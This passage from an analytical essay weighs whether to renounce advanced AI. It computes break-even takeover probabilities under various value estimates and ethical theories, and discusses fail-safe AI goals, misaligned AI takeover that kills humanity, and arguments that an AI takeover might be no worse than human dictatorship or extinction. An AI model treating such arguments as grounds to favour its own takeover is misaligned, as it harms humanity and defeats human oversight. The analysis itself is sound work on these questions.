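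Suppose flawed values lower the value of each settled future by 0.2, so that A falls from 1 to 0.8 and M from 0 to −0.2. If R stays at 0.01, p* falls from 0.99 to 0.79. Most of that fall would occur even if the value of the human-controlled future were unaffected, since lowering M alone gives a p* of 0.825.

### Designing AI to fail less badly

Gloor thinks that avoiding the worst futures may be much easier than achieving the best one, which requires researchers to get many things right at once. He therefore recommends "fail-safe measures", which would make an AI cause less suffering if people lost control of it. One is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. Another is a dummy goal for experimental systems that is useful for testing but would do little harm if a system unexpectedly became very powerful.

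Sotala and Gloor describe a proposal by Yudkowsky for preventing sign flips. Under it, engineers would never give the AI a complete representation of human values, so reversing its goal would not direct it to anything people consider worse than death. But the AI also couldn't aim directly for the best possible future. Backup goals also have problems. If an AI's backup goal were to reduce suffering, rival superintelligences could gain power over it by threatening to cause suffering.

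Tomasik would rather lose control of an AI whose goal is to minimise something, such as the number of cancer cases, than of one whose goal is to maximise something. The minimiser would be less likely to make the universe larger or fill it with new things. If an AI killed everyone, many people would want it to at least leave something complex and interesting behind, so their priorities could conflict with Tomasik's.

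Measures like these can matter as much as a large reduction in the risk of takeover. If they cut the chance that an AI-settled cosmos is worth −5 from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and m is otherwise zero, the break-even probability at r = 0.01 rises from 0.66 to 0.94.

### How bad the worst use of resources could be

The value of −5 comes from a guess by Greenblatt. He thinks the best and worst uses of computing power are roughly balanced, but per unit of computation, the worst is perhaps five times as bad as the best is good. Dai gives some credence to a much greater imbalance.

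Research on human psychology offers a little support for an imbalance. Sotala and Gloor cite a review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues that found bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. They also report that people often never fully recover from disability or the death of a spouse, while the boost from getting married or changing jobs fades almost completely. But they mention a study that found slum dwellers in Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than an outsider might expect. In any case, evolution shaped these human responses, and an AI that designed minds from scratch could make happiness last as long as it liked.

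Shulman has argued that if the most intense pleasure and suffering take equal amounts of energy to produce, a civilisation needs only a slight preference for pleasure to produce more pleasure than suffering. Sotala and Gloor point out that this argument might fail if a single authority without compassion controlled everything and prevented anyone from creating optimised happiness. A takeover by misaligned AI could produce such an authority, so Shulman's argument is a better reason for optimism about A than about M.

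The table shows how different assumptions affect the break-even probability. It gives a human-settled cosmos a value of 1 and an AI-settled cosmos a value of 0, before counting the suffering described.

| Assumption | m | p* if r = 0.01 | p* if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of resources go to suffering of equal intensity | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.495 |
| 1% chance that all resources go to the worst use | −0.05 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
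| 10% chance that all resources go to the worst use | −0.5 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| All resources certainly go to the worst use | −5 | 0.165 | 0.083 |

Greenblatt sees no strong reason to expect extreme disvalue. He expects suffering that arises as a by-product to be far less intense than the best experiences are good, and he thinks most takeovers would produce roughly zero value, with some chance of producing something valuable. The arguments about worker minds and simulations are mostly compatible with his view. They make it likely that an AI-settled cosmos would contain an enormous amount of suffering by human standards, but they give little reason to think m would be far below zero. That would require an AI to devote a large part of the cosmos to badly-off minds or to aim at suffering directly.

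A small chance of this would be enough to make Dai right about the sign. Greenblatt guesses that AI control is worth about a ninth of what he could achieve if he controlled everything himself. Suppose this figure applies to takeovers without deliberate suffering, and that the worst use of the cosmos would be worth −5 on a scale where his own control is worth 1. The average value of a takeover is then zero if the chance that it leads to the worst use is one in 46. The evidence from sign errors, threats and malicious language models is far too weak to show whether the real chance is higher or lower.

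The figures in the table also assume that people would use all the resources of a human-settled cosmos in the best way. If they achieved only a third of that value, which is one reading of what Greenblatt expects, the worst use would be fifteen times as bad as a human-settled cosmos is good. A 10 per cent chance of the worst use would then make m equal to −1.5 and, with r still at 0.01, lower p* from 0.66 to about 0.40.

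## How good a human-settled cosmos would be

Others share Greenblatt's doubt that people would make the best use of the universe. Because m and r are fractions of A, any good or harm under AI control counts for more by comparison if people would achieve less.

Suppose the best future that people could realistically achieve has a value of 1, and R is still 0.01 on that scale. If A is 1 and M is −0.1, the break-even probability p* is 0.99/1.1, or 0.90. If A is only 0.3, there is less to gain from success, and p* falls to 0.29/0.4, or about 0.73. If M is +0.1, renouncing is the worse choice for either value of A, because even a takeover would be better than the restrained future.

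| A | p* if M = −0.1 and R = 0.01 | p* if M = −0.1 and R is 1% of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The middle column applies if AI itself spoils the human future, for instance by giving a small group total power. But if people waste the galaxies because of what they want, a humanity that gave up AI and settled the galaxies later would waste them too. In the last column, R therefore shrinks along with A, and r stays at 0.01. If M is zero, p* then stays at 0.99 however small A is. In this case, a disappointing human future changes the decision only for someone who thinks an AI-settled cosmos would be better or worse than an empty one.

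### Why people might rarely want what we disvalue

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for optimism without predicting what future people will do. They compare the preferences of whoever shapes the future with those we would have after long, well-informed reflection. The two could be parallel, with future agents wanting what we would want. They could also be orthogonal, with future agents caring about things that leave us indifferent, such as arranging stars in patterns, or anti-parallel, with future agents seeking exactly what we think is bad.

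Future people who care about moral reflection should be better at it than we are, since they will know more and have more time. This makes their preferences more likely to align with ours. If their values drift instead, there are vastly more ways to end up wanting something irrelevant to our values than the opposite of what we want. So what future people do on purpose should be good or neutral on average.

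The argument applies less to what human settlers do by accident. They might create enormous numbers of powerless minds as tools, and nobody knows whether such minds would feel good or bad by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, but that designed minds need not inherit this. They also think that a mind built to be as happy as possible would have much more welfare than a tool made with the same resources, and that more people will want to build blissful minds than tormented ones.

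Invented numbers show where this could fail. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of the cosmos on the happiest possible minds and 0.1 per cent on the most miserable ones, and that misery counts five times as much as happiness. Together, these deliberately created minds are worth 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. Sentient tools use the rest of the cosmos. If their lives are slightly bad, at −0.001 per unit of resources, A is still positive, at about 0.004. If their lives are worse, at −0.01, A is about −0.005. Whether the future is good or bad overall then depends on how well the tools' lives go, which is why Brauner and Grosse-Holz stress that a little concern for such minds could make a large difference.

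They conclude that human settlement of space has positive expected value on most views that count only welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. They expect it to be negative only on views that give fairly strong priority to preventing suffering.

Extrapolating from the present gives no clear answer. Most people seem content with their lives, but most farm animals live in factory farms. For every human there are about ten thousand wild vertebrates and at least a hundred million insects and spiders, many of which die painfully soon after birth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a civilisation like ours spreading through space with its animals. The total value is positive if each creature is weighted by its number of neurons, and negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under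 the first rule and a thousandth under the second, so small wild animals dominate the second total. Biology does not settle which rule is right, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing other assumptions could also reverse the result.

Future people might be able to decide against settling space if it looked like a mistake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this option is worth only about 0.07, in a model where they are 90 per cent confident that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9. People thoughtful enough to hold back for moral reasons would probably have settled the galaxies decently anyway, while cruel or indifferent rulers would settle them regardless.

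### Reasons to expect less

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) thinks this optimistic case considers only a small part of the evidence. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which researches digital minds and the widening of moral concern. He agrees that technology helps people carry out their intentions, but argues that many of those intentions harm others. A spacefaring civilisation might create sentient beings for sport hunting, dangerous work, punishment or threats.

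Anthis treats factory farming as evidence both for and against the view that people seldom seek harm. Farmers want cheap meat, and the suffering is a side effect. But people could end it and choose not to, so in another sense it is intentional. Either way, factory farming shows that a society can contain suffering on a huge scale without many cruel members. The animals can't vote, strike or leave, and he expects that small, strange digital minds that also lack political power could be very numerous.

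Another of his arguments is central to the comparison between parallel and anti-parallel preferences. Suffering may be simpler than value and so easier to produce. If a good future requires happiness, freedom, variety and much else, while a bad one requires only pain, agents with irrelevant goals will seldom create much that is good but may well create something bad as a side effect. Someone who thinks value is fragile therefore can't take much comfort from the rarity of sadists. That rarity is more reassuring if simple happiness is enough for a good future, because happiness would then be about as easy to produce as misery.

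Anthis scored each argument for and against human expansion by how much evidence he thought it gave, then combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive. He advises readers to take these results with "golf balls of salt". The percentages show how the total of one person's scores varies with the method used to combine them. They are not the probabilities of good and bad futures, and can't be used to set a value for A.

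*Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* also argues that extinction may be the lesser evil, given how bad the future could be. Its writers produced it for an exercise in criticism. They all started with relatively little background knowledge and had already committed to that side. Their agreement with Anthis is therefore weak independent evidence, though the arguments may still be sound.

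Pessimism about humans doesn't by itself favour human extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that someone who expects human settlement to be bad should probably expect settlement by strangers to be worse. Suppose human settlement is worth −1, and others would have a one-in-four chance of settling the same galaxies if humans vanished. Human survival is then better if those others would do more than four times as much harm as humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think nearly all moral views would prefer a cosmos inspired by human values to one run by AI with arbitrary values. Anthis calls that comparison extremely unclear for someone who counts only suffering.

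If both settled futures are bad, renunciation and alignment can both look attractive. With A at −0.2, M at −0.5 and R at 0.01, giving up advanced AI is better than building it, whatever the risk of takeover. If someone will build it regardless, aligned AI is still less bad than misaligned AI.

### Surviving without flourishing

MacAskill is more hopeful that A is positive but doubts that it is large. He separates the chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, which he calls Surviving, from the value of the future if we avoid it, which he calls Flourishing. Because he groups AI takeover with extinction, Flourishing is close to A, although it also covers futures in which people survive without building advanced AI.

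His illustrative figures, which he describes as close to his own views, are an 80 per cent chance of survival and, if we survive, a future 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising the value of the surviving futures from 0.1 to 1 would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising it only to 0.125 would gain as much as removing the risk entirely. If the chance of survival were 99 per cent and the future were worth only 0.01, raising its value to 1 would gain almost 10,000 times as much as removing the risk.

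These ratios measure the size of two problems but not which is easier to solve, and MacAskill regards doubts about whether anyone can improve the distant future as the strongest objection to his view. The ratios also have little bearing on renunciation. With M at zero and R at 0.01, raising A from 0.1 to 0.125 raises p* only from 0.90 to 0.92.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that a surviving civilisation could waste nine tenths of its potential even if most people would call its future wonderful. In the paper's example, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. War has ended, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Yet a total utilitarian would object that this civilisation has left almost every galaxy empty. Someone who values knowledge and friendship for their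 own sake might see a loss even in a richer cosmos if it were full of machines that feel only bliss, while a hedonist might see a loss if there were too few of those machines.

The values in this argument are based on comparing futures with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between those two. So if the future of the hundred billion happy people is worth less than 0.5, the coin toss would be better for the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this claim isn't intuitively obvious.

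A toy model shows how one flaw could remove most of a future's value. It treats that value as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average product halves with every factor added. With five factors, the average is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about 6.5 per cent as much as one at the 99.9th percentile.

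That is near MacAskill's estimate, but the agreement means little because the number of factors is arbitrary. With ten factors the average would be about a thousandth, and with a hundred, less than 10⁻³⁰. The factors might also be correlated, since a society wise enough to get one right may get others right, and this would make very good futures more common.

The model also can't represent futures worse than nothing, because no factor can fall below zero. This omission could matter more than the number of factors. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should weigh perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness once we allow for moral uncertainty. At a weight of ten, a future otherwise worth 0.1 would lose all its value if 1 per cent of the cosmos were filled with suffering as intense as the best happiness. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more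 often than they create bad ones.

Some people reject the demanding standard. They think what matters most is that humanity goes on with something like its present values, in which case a long and happy human civilisation may be close to the best future. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* treats such "humanity forever" views as less secure than they first appear but not hopeless. It also cautions that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren. Our own world with all the harm removed might be worth that little, though anyone living there would think it marvellous.

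### Whether people would aim at the best future

Even if the best futures are rare among the possible ones, people could easily reach one if everyone aimed for it. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Arguments about how people could steer towards the best futures raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. These estimates are judgements, and the tenfold change after new arguments suggests that they could change again.

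MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best. People with different moral views agree today about health and education largely because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has them, a hedonist and someone who values achievement will want to build different kinds of lives. They compare this to travellers who set out from one spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

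Superintelligent advisers would correct mistakes about facts and logic, but people might ask them only how to get what they already want. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem alien to most people, and they may learn it without caring about it. If there isn't, there is no obvious reason to expect people to reach the same conclusions after reflection. Even two classical utilitarians, who agree that only happiness and suffering matter, could disagree about which possible experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

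Alignment does not solve this problem, because an AI that does what its users want will help someone who wants to own galaxies as well as it helps a philanthropist. Barnett expects aligned AI to mainly serve the private consumption of the people it answers to.

The usual reply is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first, whereas saving a thousandth life does as much good as saving the first, so even someone with a weak wish to do good might eventually spend most of a vast fortune on it. Forethought thinks this argument has some force, but notes that today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year. Their combined wealth is about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, so their giving is about 6 per cent of that income. Selfish wishes can also grow without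 limit. Someone might want twice as many years of bliss, or more galactic monuments than a rival has.

If 6 per cent of the cosmos went to the best possible use and the rest went to private spending that achieved a hundredth as much per galaxy, A would be about 0.07. This calculation is generous to philanthropy, since little of it aims at the best possible use of resources, but it assumes that resources stay divided in proportion to wealth.

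Trade could do much better. A collector who cares far more than anyone else about Roman coins showing Julius Caesar can acquire most of them with a small share of the world's money. Similarly, people who want a happy, familiar society might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority of total utilitarians. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential, if the target is as small as they believe. But trade fails if the majority also has uses for distant galaxies, or if one group can profit by threatening to create what another group hates.

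### Other people's values might miss the target too

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the argument that value is fragile should apply only to AI. Yudkowsky warns that a powerful mind with slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing worth having. But humans' values also differ from one another. If small differences are disastrous when a superintelligence acts on them, a future shaped by someone else's considered values might seem nearly as worthless to you as one shaped by an AI.

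One answer is that humans share the same brain design and much of their culture, so their values may converge as they learn more. This may well be right, but it needs separate evidence. Someone could also conclude that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky suggests, so that futures shaped by other people's values would be good even if not ideal. That would also improve the outlook for a cosmos settled by AI, since an AI trained on human writing might have values close enough to ours for its future to be worth something.

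The bet changes if fragility extends to other people. Suppose your own ideal future is worth 1 and an AI-settled cosmos is worth 0.001. If other people would achieve the full value of 1, m is 0.001, and p* at r = 0.01 is 0.99. If they would achieve only 0.01, m rises to 0.1, and no risk of takeover, however high, justifies renunciation. But if extreme suffering is likely enough to bring M down to −0.05, the same fall in A from 1 to 0.01 lowers m from −0.05 to −5 and p* from 0.94 to 0.165.

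### Takeover by people

A human-settled cosmos could also be ruled by a dictator. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly might help that person seize the world, and this would count towards A because no AI had acted against its owner's wishes. Tom Davidson (2025), a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that such a future could be worse than an AI takeover. People often fall short of their own moral standards, and evolution frequently rewarded selfishness and cruelty. Developers have more control over what AI training rewards than anyone had over evolution, and Davidson thought the language models of the time seemed more patient and honest than most people. But seizing power selects for ruthlessness in both people and AI, so ordinary people and ordinary models are poor guides to how a ruler of either kind would behave.

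Wider variation in values doesn't automatically lower expected value, although a common objection is that AI values could vary much more than human ones. A tyrant still knows what pain is like and usually cares about somebody, whereas an AI might want almost anything. But suppose a human dictator's future is worth 0.02, while an AI's has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 0.3 and is otherwise worth nothing. The AI's average is then higher, at 0.03. Adding a 1 per cent chance that the AI produces a future worth −5 lowers its average to −0.02. Human tyrants could also produce terrible futures, because they can be vengeful, whereas an indifferent AI has no reason to hate anyone. If the dictator also had a 1 per cent chance of producing a future worth −5, the human average would fall to about −0.03.

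Some readers of Forethought's drafts thought even a dictator, given good advice and time to reflect, would probably discover what was truly valuable and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, for the same reasons they doubt that people in general will converge on what is valuable. A sole ruler would also have nobody to trade with, which rules out what they consider the most promising route to a great future.

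Suppose that free societies with aligned AI would be worth 0.1 and a dictatorship 0.02. If there is a 30 per cent chance that success in controlling AI ends in dictatorship, A falls from 0.1 to 0.076. With M fixed at −0.1 and R at 0.01, this lowers p* from 0.45 to about 0.38.

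## How ethical theories rank the futures

The value of each future also depends on the ethical theory someone uses to judge it. The following example uses invented amounts and keeps them fixed, so that only the theory changes. A human-settled cosmos would contain 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, where a unit of either is equally intense and lasts equally long. A restrained humanity would have a hundredth as much of each, or 1 unit of happiness and 0.01 of suffering. An AI-settled cosmos would contain 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, all in minds that the AI made as tools, and the takeover would kill everyone alive at the time. An empty cosmos would contain no happiness or suffering.

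### Total utilitarianism and other population theories

A total utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness. The human-settled cosmos scores 99, the restrained future 0.99, the empty cosmos 0 and the AI-settled cosmos −1, so p* is about 0.98.

Population ethics is the study of choices that affect how many people exist, or which people. Total utilitarians have to accept what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: a sufficiently large world of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a world of billions, however happy those billions are. *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017) surveys the alternatives and finds serious objections to all of them. Philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy certain sets of attractive requirements in full, so choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

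Average utilitarians, for example, care about the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose that past lives average 5, that lives would average 10 in a human-settled cosmos and 9 in a restrained future, and that the AI's machines would feel nothing. If future people greatly outnumber past ones, the overall averages are about 10 and 9, while a takeover leaves the average at 5. Then p* is (10 − 9)/(10 − 5) = 0.2, which is low because settling billions of galaxies barely raises the average.

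Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this changes if the universe contains a large enough "background population" of lives our choices don't affect, such as those of animals that died long ago. Adding n lives of welfare w to a much larger background population of N lives with average welfare b raises the overall average by roughly n(w − b)/N. The gain grows with n, so the number of people matters again and p* moves back towards 1.

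The average utilitarian then reasons much like someone who thinks that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level. The choice of level can reverse the ranking. If the level is 12 and people in a human-settled cosmos have a welfare of 10, each additional person makes the world worse, and the human-settled cosmos is far worse than the restrained future.

### Suffering-focused ethics

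People who give priority to preventing suffering often start from the idea that a couple wrong nobody by deciding not to have a happy child, but do something terrible if they knowingly create a child whose whole life will be agony. Some also think no amount of pleasure for one person can make up for another's torture. The main objection is that strong versions of the view imply that a lifeless universe is better than one with billions of wonderful lives and a few severe pains.

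These views differ in how much weight they give to suffering, and that weight matters a great deal when deciding whether to give up advanced AI forever. The table shows happiness minus suffering, with suffering multiplied by the weight.

| Weight on suffering | Human-settled | Restrained | AI-settled | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | −1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.9 | −19 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 | −99 | 0.33 |
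| 90 | 10 | 0.1 | −179 | 0.05 |
| 150 | −50 | −0.5 | −299 | none: renouncing is always better |

Both human futures have zero value when suffering is weighted 100 times as heavily as happiness, because people in each are assumed to have 100 times as much happiness as suffering. A larger human population is better below that weight and worse above it. At a weight of 150, the empty cosmos is best, followed by the restrained future, the human-settled cosmos and the AI-settled one. Renouncing advanced AI is then the better choice even if there is no risk of takeover.

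Aligned AI might improve the mix by ending disease, for example. If it halved the suffering in the human-settled cosmos, that future would score 25 at a weight of 150, and building AI would be the better choice if the risk of takeover were below about 8 per cent. A strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, would need a much larger reduction to favour building. On Bostrom's lower estimate, a settled supercluster would hold ten trillion times as many people as Earth, so each would have to suffer less than a ten-trillionth as much as a person in the restrained future.

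If the AI's machines felt nothing, the AI-settled cosmos would score zero. At a weight of 150, it would be better than either human future, and building AI would be the better choice if takeover were more than 99 per cent likely. Few people who want to reduce suffering would accept this as a reason to let AI kill everyone.

### Dying out and no longer existing

The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and he thinks it would be better if there were no more people. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats this as an extreme version of the view that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting. But Benatar accepts extinction only if people choose to have no more children, and he rejects killing. His position is consistent because the process of going extinct is different from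 the condition of being extinct.

Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether being extinct would be a further loss. On equivalence views, human extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. On further-loss views, the absence of later generations is also bad. People who favour extinction think being extinct would be an improvement, although most of them object to any violent way of bringing it about.

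Three imaginary superintelligences show how these positions differ. The first persuades everyone, with honest arguments, to stop having children, and humanity dies out peacefully over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view has no objection, while the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the worst of all crimes. The second kills everyone with engineered diseases. Both sides condemn this, but someone who counts further losses may think the eight billion deaths are a small part of what makes it bad. The third kills everyone instantly, painlessly and without warning. Here people with equivalence views disagree about whether death harms someone who never experiences it.

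Extinction could also be worse than an ordinary catastrophe with almost as many deaths because people might suffer more before they died. People facing disaster often take comfort in the thought that others will carry on. If they knew that nobody would, their last months could be much more miserable.

Some of the further losses might be smaller after an AI takeover than after an asteroid strike. An AI might finish humanity's scientific work, and happy digital minds might replace some of the happiness that future people would have had. But the AI might care nothing for music or for the memory of the dead. Some definitions of "humanity" can obscure what would be lost. Bostrom has used the word to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under either definition, an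 AI could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction".

### Counting only people alive today

Someone who gives moral weight only to existing people cares about their deaths but not about the future generations who will never be born. On this view, if a takeover kills everyone, a cosmos settled by AI is no better or worse than an empty one, whatever the machines later feel.

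The break-even probability then depends on years of life. Suppose that people have 40 more years on average if humanity renounces AI, 1,000 if AI goes well, and none if it goes badly. Then

p* = (1,000 − 40)/(1,000 − 0) = 0.96.

If success brings only 80 years, p* is (80 − 40)/80 = 0.5. A longer life therefore raises p* a lot at first, but going from 1,000 years to a million would add only about four percentage points.

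A takeover might spare some people. If half survived and lived their usual 40 years, M would be 20 years and p* in the first case would rise to 0.98. Bostrom notes that universal death is far from certain and that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100 per cent. But that chance depends on how the survivors fare. If the AI kept them alive in misery, M would fall below zero.

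Bostrom's threshold of 97 per cent comes from the same calculation, with 1,400 years in place of 1,000. Jones's thresholds are much lower. In his second model, AI carries a single risk of killing everyone. If it succeeds, economic growth rises from 2 to 10 per cent a year. In one version, the yearly death rate also falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risks that Jones finds worth taking.

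| Risk-aversion coefficient | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 3, even immediate infinite consumption raises the first threshold only from 1.9 to 2.6 per cent. In Jones's model, by contrast, an additional year of life is worth as much as the years before it.

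Jones's totals also include people born later, although they count for less the further in the future they live, so he does not take a pure existing-person view. The effect of giving later generations more weight depends on whether death rates fall. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, the threshold falls from about 7 to 3 per cent if death rates stay the same, because more future people are at risk. If death rates halve, it rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because those people also live longer. Part of that rise occurs because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality permanently speeds up population growth. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent, the same as in the 80-year case above.

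Bostrom's calculation treats every year of life as equally valuable, but he also tests a model in which extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. He uses a coefficient of 0.26 from health economics research, which makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. The two break-even probabilities in the worked example then fall from 0.96 to 0.91 and from 0.5 to 0.40.

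A much stronger version of the same idea holds that living past about 70 adds little to the value of a life. On this view, AI would mainly expose young people to the risk of losing years they could already expect. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people confuse old age with illness and loneliness, and he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

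Conflicts between people also disappear in averages. If AI would add 40 years to everyone's life, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 89 per cent, but someone with 70 years left should accept at most 36 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours building sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose.

Bostrom says in a note that the risk can also represent the expected share of people who die. Taken literally, this would make it worthwhile to kill 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would call that an atrocity. His later models reduce the problem by including diminishing returns and priority for the worst off, but a rule that only adds up years does not account for anyone's right to refuse the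 gamble.

People who count only the living should still sometimes favour delaying advanced AI. In Bostrom's basic timing model, about 2.5 per cent of the living die during each year of delay. If the risk from AI is 50 per cent today and safety research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, the best delay under his formula is just over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. Individual deaths don't count against delay in the long-run survival model discussed earlier, so with the same rate of progress it is best to wait until the risk is about 1 per cent.

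### Partiality to humanity

Some people value the human species or its culture for its own sake, apart from how much happiness it produces. Mogensen describes a conservative version of this view, associated with the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, on which people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Samuel Scheffler similarly argues that someone who values singing, friendship or family jokes normally wants them to last, and would feel a loss on learning that they were about to disappear, even if something equally good took their place.

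A conservative would probably rank both human futures well above the AI-settled and empty ones, but might not put the human-settled cosmos first. Mogensen points out that someone who wants to preserve humanity has reason to exclude descendants whose minds and bodies have become radically alien. If aligned AI would turn people into such beings and renunciation would not, then on this view the restrained future is better, and renouncing advanced AI is the better choice at every probability of takeover.

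The objection to partiality is that it is speciesist, as discussed earlier. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, similarly argue that AI systems could differ from humans in no morally relevant way, and that we would owe such systems similar consideration. They add that creating them would probably give us extra duties to them, like those parents have to their children. Shiller even sees the better lives of artificial successors as a reason to let humanity end.

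Someone can accept that AI systems have equal moral status and still favour humans, just as parents favour their own children without thinking that other children matter less. The comparison also suggests that such partiality has limits. A parent may save their own child before a stranger's, but letting a million strangers' children die to do so is much harder to justify.

A calculation shows how strong the partiality has to be for renunciation to be right. Let C be the extra value of humanity surviving in charge of its own future, on a scale where the welfare in a human-settled cosmos is worth 1. Then A is 1 + C and R is 0.01 + C. If the AI-settled cosmos contains half as much welfare, M is 0.5, and renunciation can be right only if C is greater than 0.49, which makes human survival worth almost half a universe of happy lives. If C is 1, p* is 0.66, and if C is 10, it is about 0.09. Someone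 whose concern for humanity remains large when weighed against the welfare of a whole cosmos could accept such values of C, but a total utilitarian who adds a modest preference for their own kind could not.

If M is zero or negative, renunciation can be justified without partiality, although partiality still lowers p*. With M at zero, setting C to 1 lowers p* from 0.99 to 0.495. A takeover that left humans safe on Earth might preserve much of what a conservative values, which would raise M.

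### Dividing credence among theories

Many people are unsure which of these theories is right. If they act on the one they find most plausible, and their credence in it is only 10 per cent, they might choose an option that they are 90 per cent sure is much worse. *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) examines an approach that avoids this by maximising expected moral value. An option's expected moral value is the sum of its values on each theory, each multiplied by the credence in that theory.

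Weighting ethical theories by credence requires a common scale for their values. In an example from Greaves and Ord, one population has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, and another has 16 people with an average of 25. The larger population's average is 25 lower, but its total is 200 higher (400 rather than 200). Someone who gives average and total utilitarianism a credence of one half each and uses these numbers should choose the larger population. But multiplying all of average utilitarianism's numbers by a million would not change how it ranks populations, and the same person should then choose the smaller one.

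One solution is to use something that two theories both value as a common unit. A total utilitarian and someone who counts only existing people agree that an extra good year for a living person is valuable, so that year can be the unit. Suppose the risk of takeover is 70 per cent and success would give living people 80 years each. For someone who counts only existing people, building is worth an expected 24 years per person and renouncing 40, so renouncing is better by about 130 billion years of life in total. A supercluster with 10²³ inhabitants for a billion years would contain 10³² years of life. If r is 0.01 and m is 0, a total utilitarian prefers building by 0.29 of that, or 2.9 × 10³¹ years. Building therefore has the higher expected moral value unless the credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 200 billion billion.

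Greaves and Ord call this overpowering, and show that it happens across a wide range of theories as populations become very large. They have some sympathy with readers who take it as a reason to reject the whole approach. It is hard to believe that people should follow a theory they are almost certain is false.

Other theories can dominate in the same way as total utilitarianism. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that theories giving suffering and happiness unequal weight can also have unlimited stakes. Suppose someone gives 90 per cent credence to total utilitarianism and 10 per cent to a theory that weights suffering 150 times as heavily as happiness. If they compare the theories by assuming that both value a unit of happiness equally, p* falls from 0.98 to 0.72, using the earlier amounts of happiness and suffering. But they could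 just as well assume that both disvalue a unit of suffering equally. The second theory then gives happiness only 1/150 of its usual value, and p* stays at 0.98. Both calculations use the same credences and facts, and nothing in either theory settles which scale is right.

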